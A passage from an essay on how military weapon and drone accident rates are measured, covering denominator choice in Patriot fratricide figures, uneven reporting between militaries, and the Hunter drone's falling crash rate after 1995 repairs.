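The choice of denominator can also greatly change the apparent accident rate. In 2003, the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, a figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory recorded as unacceptable. As a share of friendly flights, which were very numerous, the rate was about 0.005%. Both figures are correct, but the Patriot looks far more dangerous when judged by its engagements than by the number of friendly flights.

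Official statistics mostly leave out the loss of cheap drones. The American category of serious mishaps covers deaths, severe injuries, the loss of large aircraft and damage above a set cost, so the loss of a $1,000 quadcopter doesn't count.

Uneven reporting, which already distorted the comparison of seven countries, is probably the most serious bias. If one military has three accidents per 100,000 hours and publishes 90% of them, while another has nine and publishes 20%, their published rates will be 2.7 and 1.8, and the more dangerous force will look safer. Weak testers probably do report less, because a military without an independent office has fewer people whose job is to record failures. If Sagan is right about how organisations protect themselves, the gap in reporting will be widest after the worst accidents.

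Comparisons within one force are more trustworthy because the rules for counting accidents stay roughly the same. After a run of crashes in 1995, the US Army and the manufacturer of the Hunter reconnaissance drone investigated the failures and replaced unreliable parts. According to a 2003 Pentagon reliability study, the Hunter's accident rate fell from 255 per 100,000 flight hours before 1996 to 16 afterward. Crews also gained experience, which may explain some of the improvement, but experience alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold drop.
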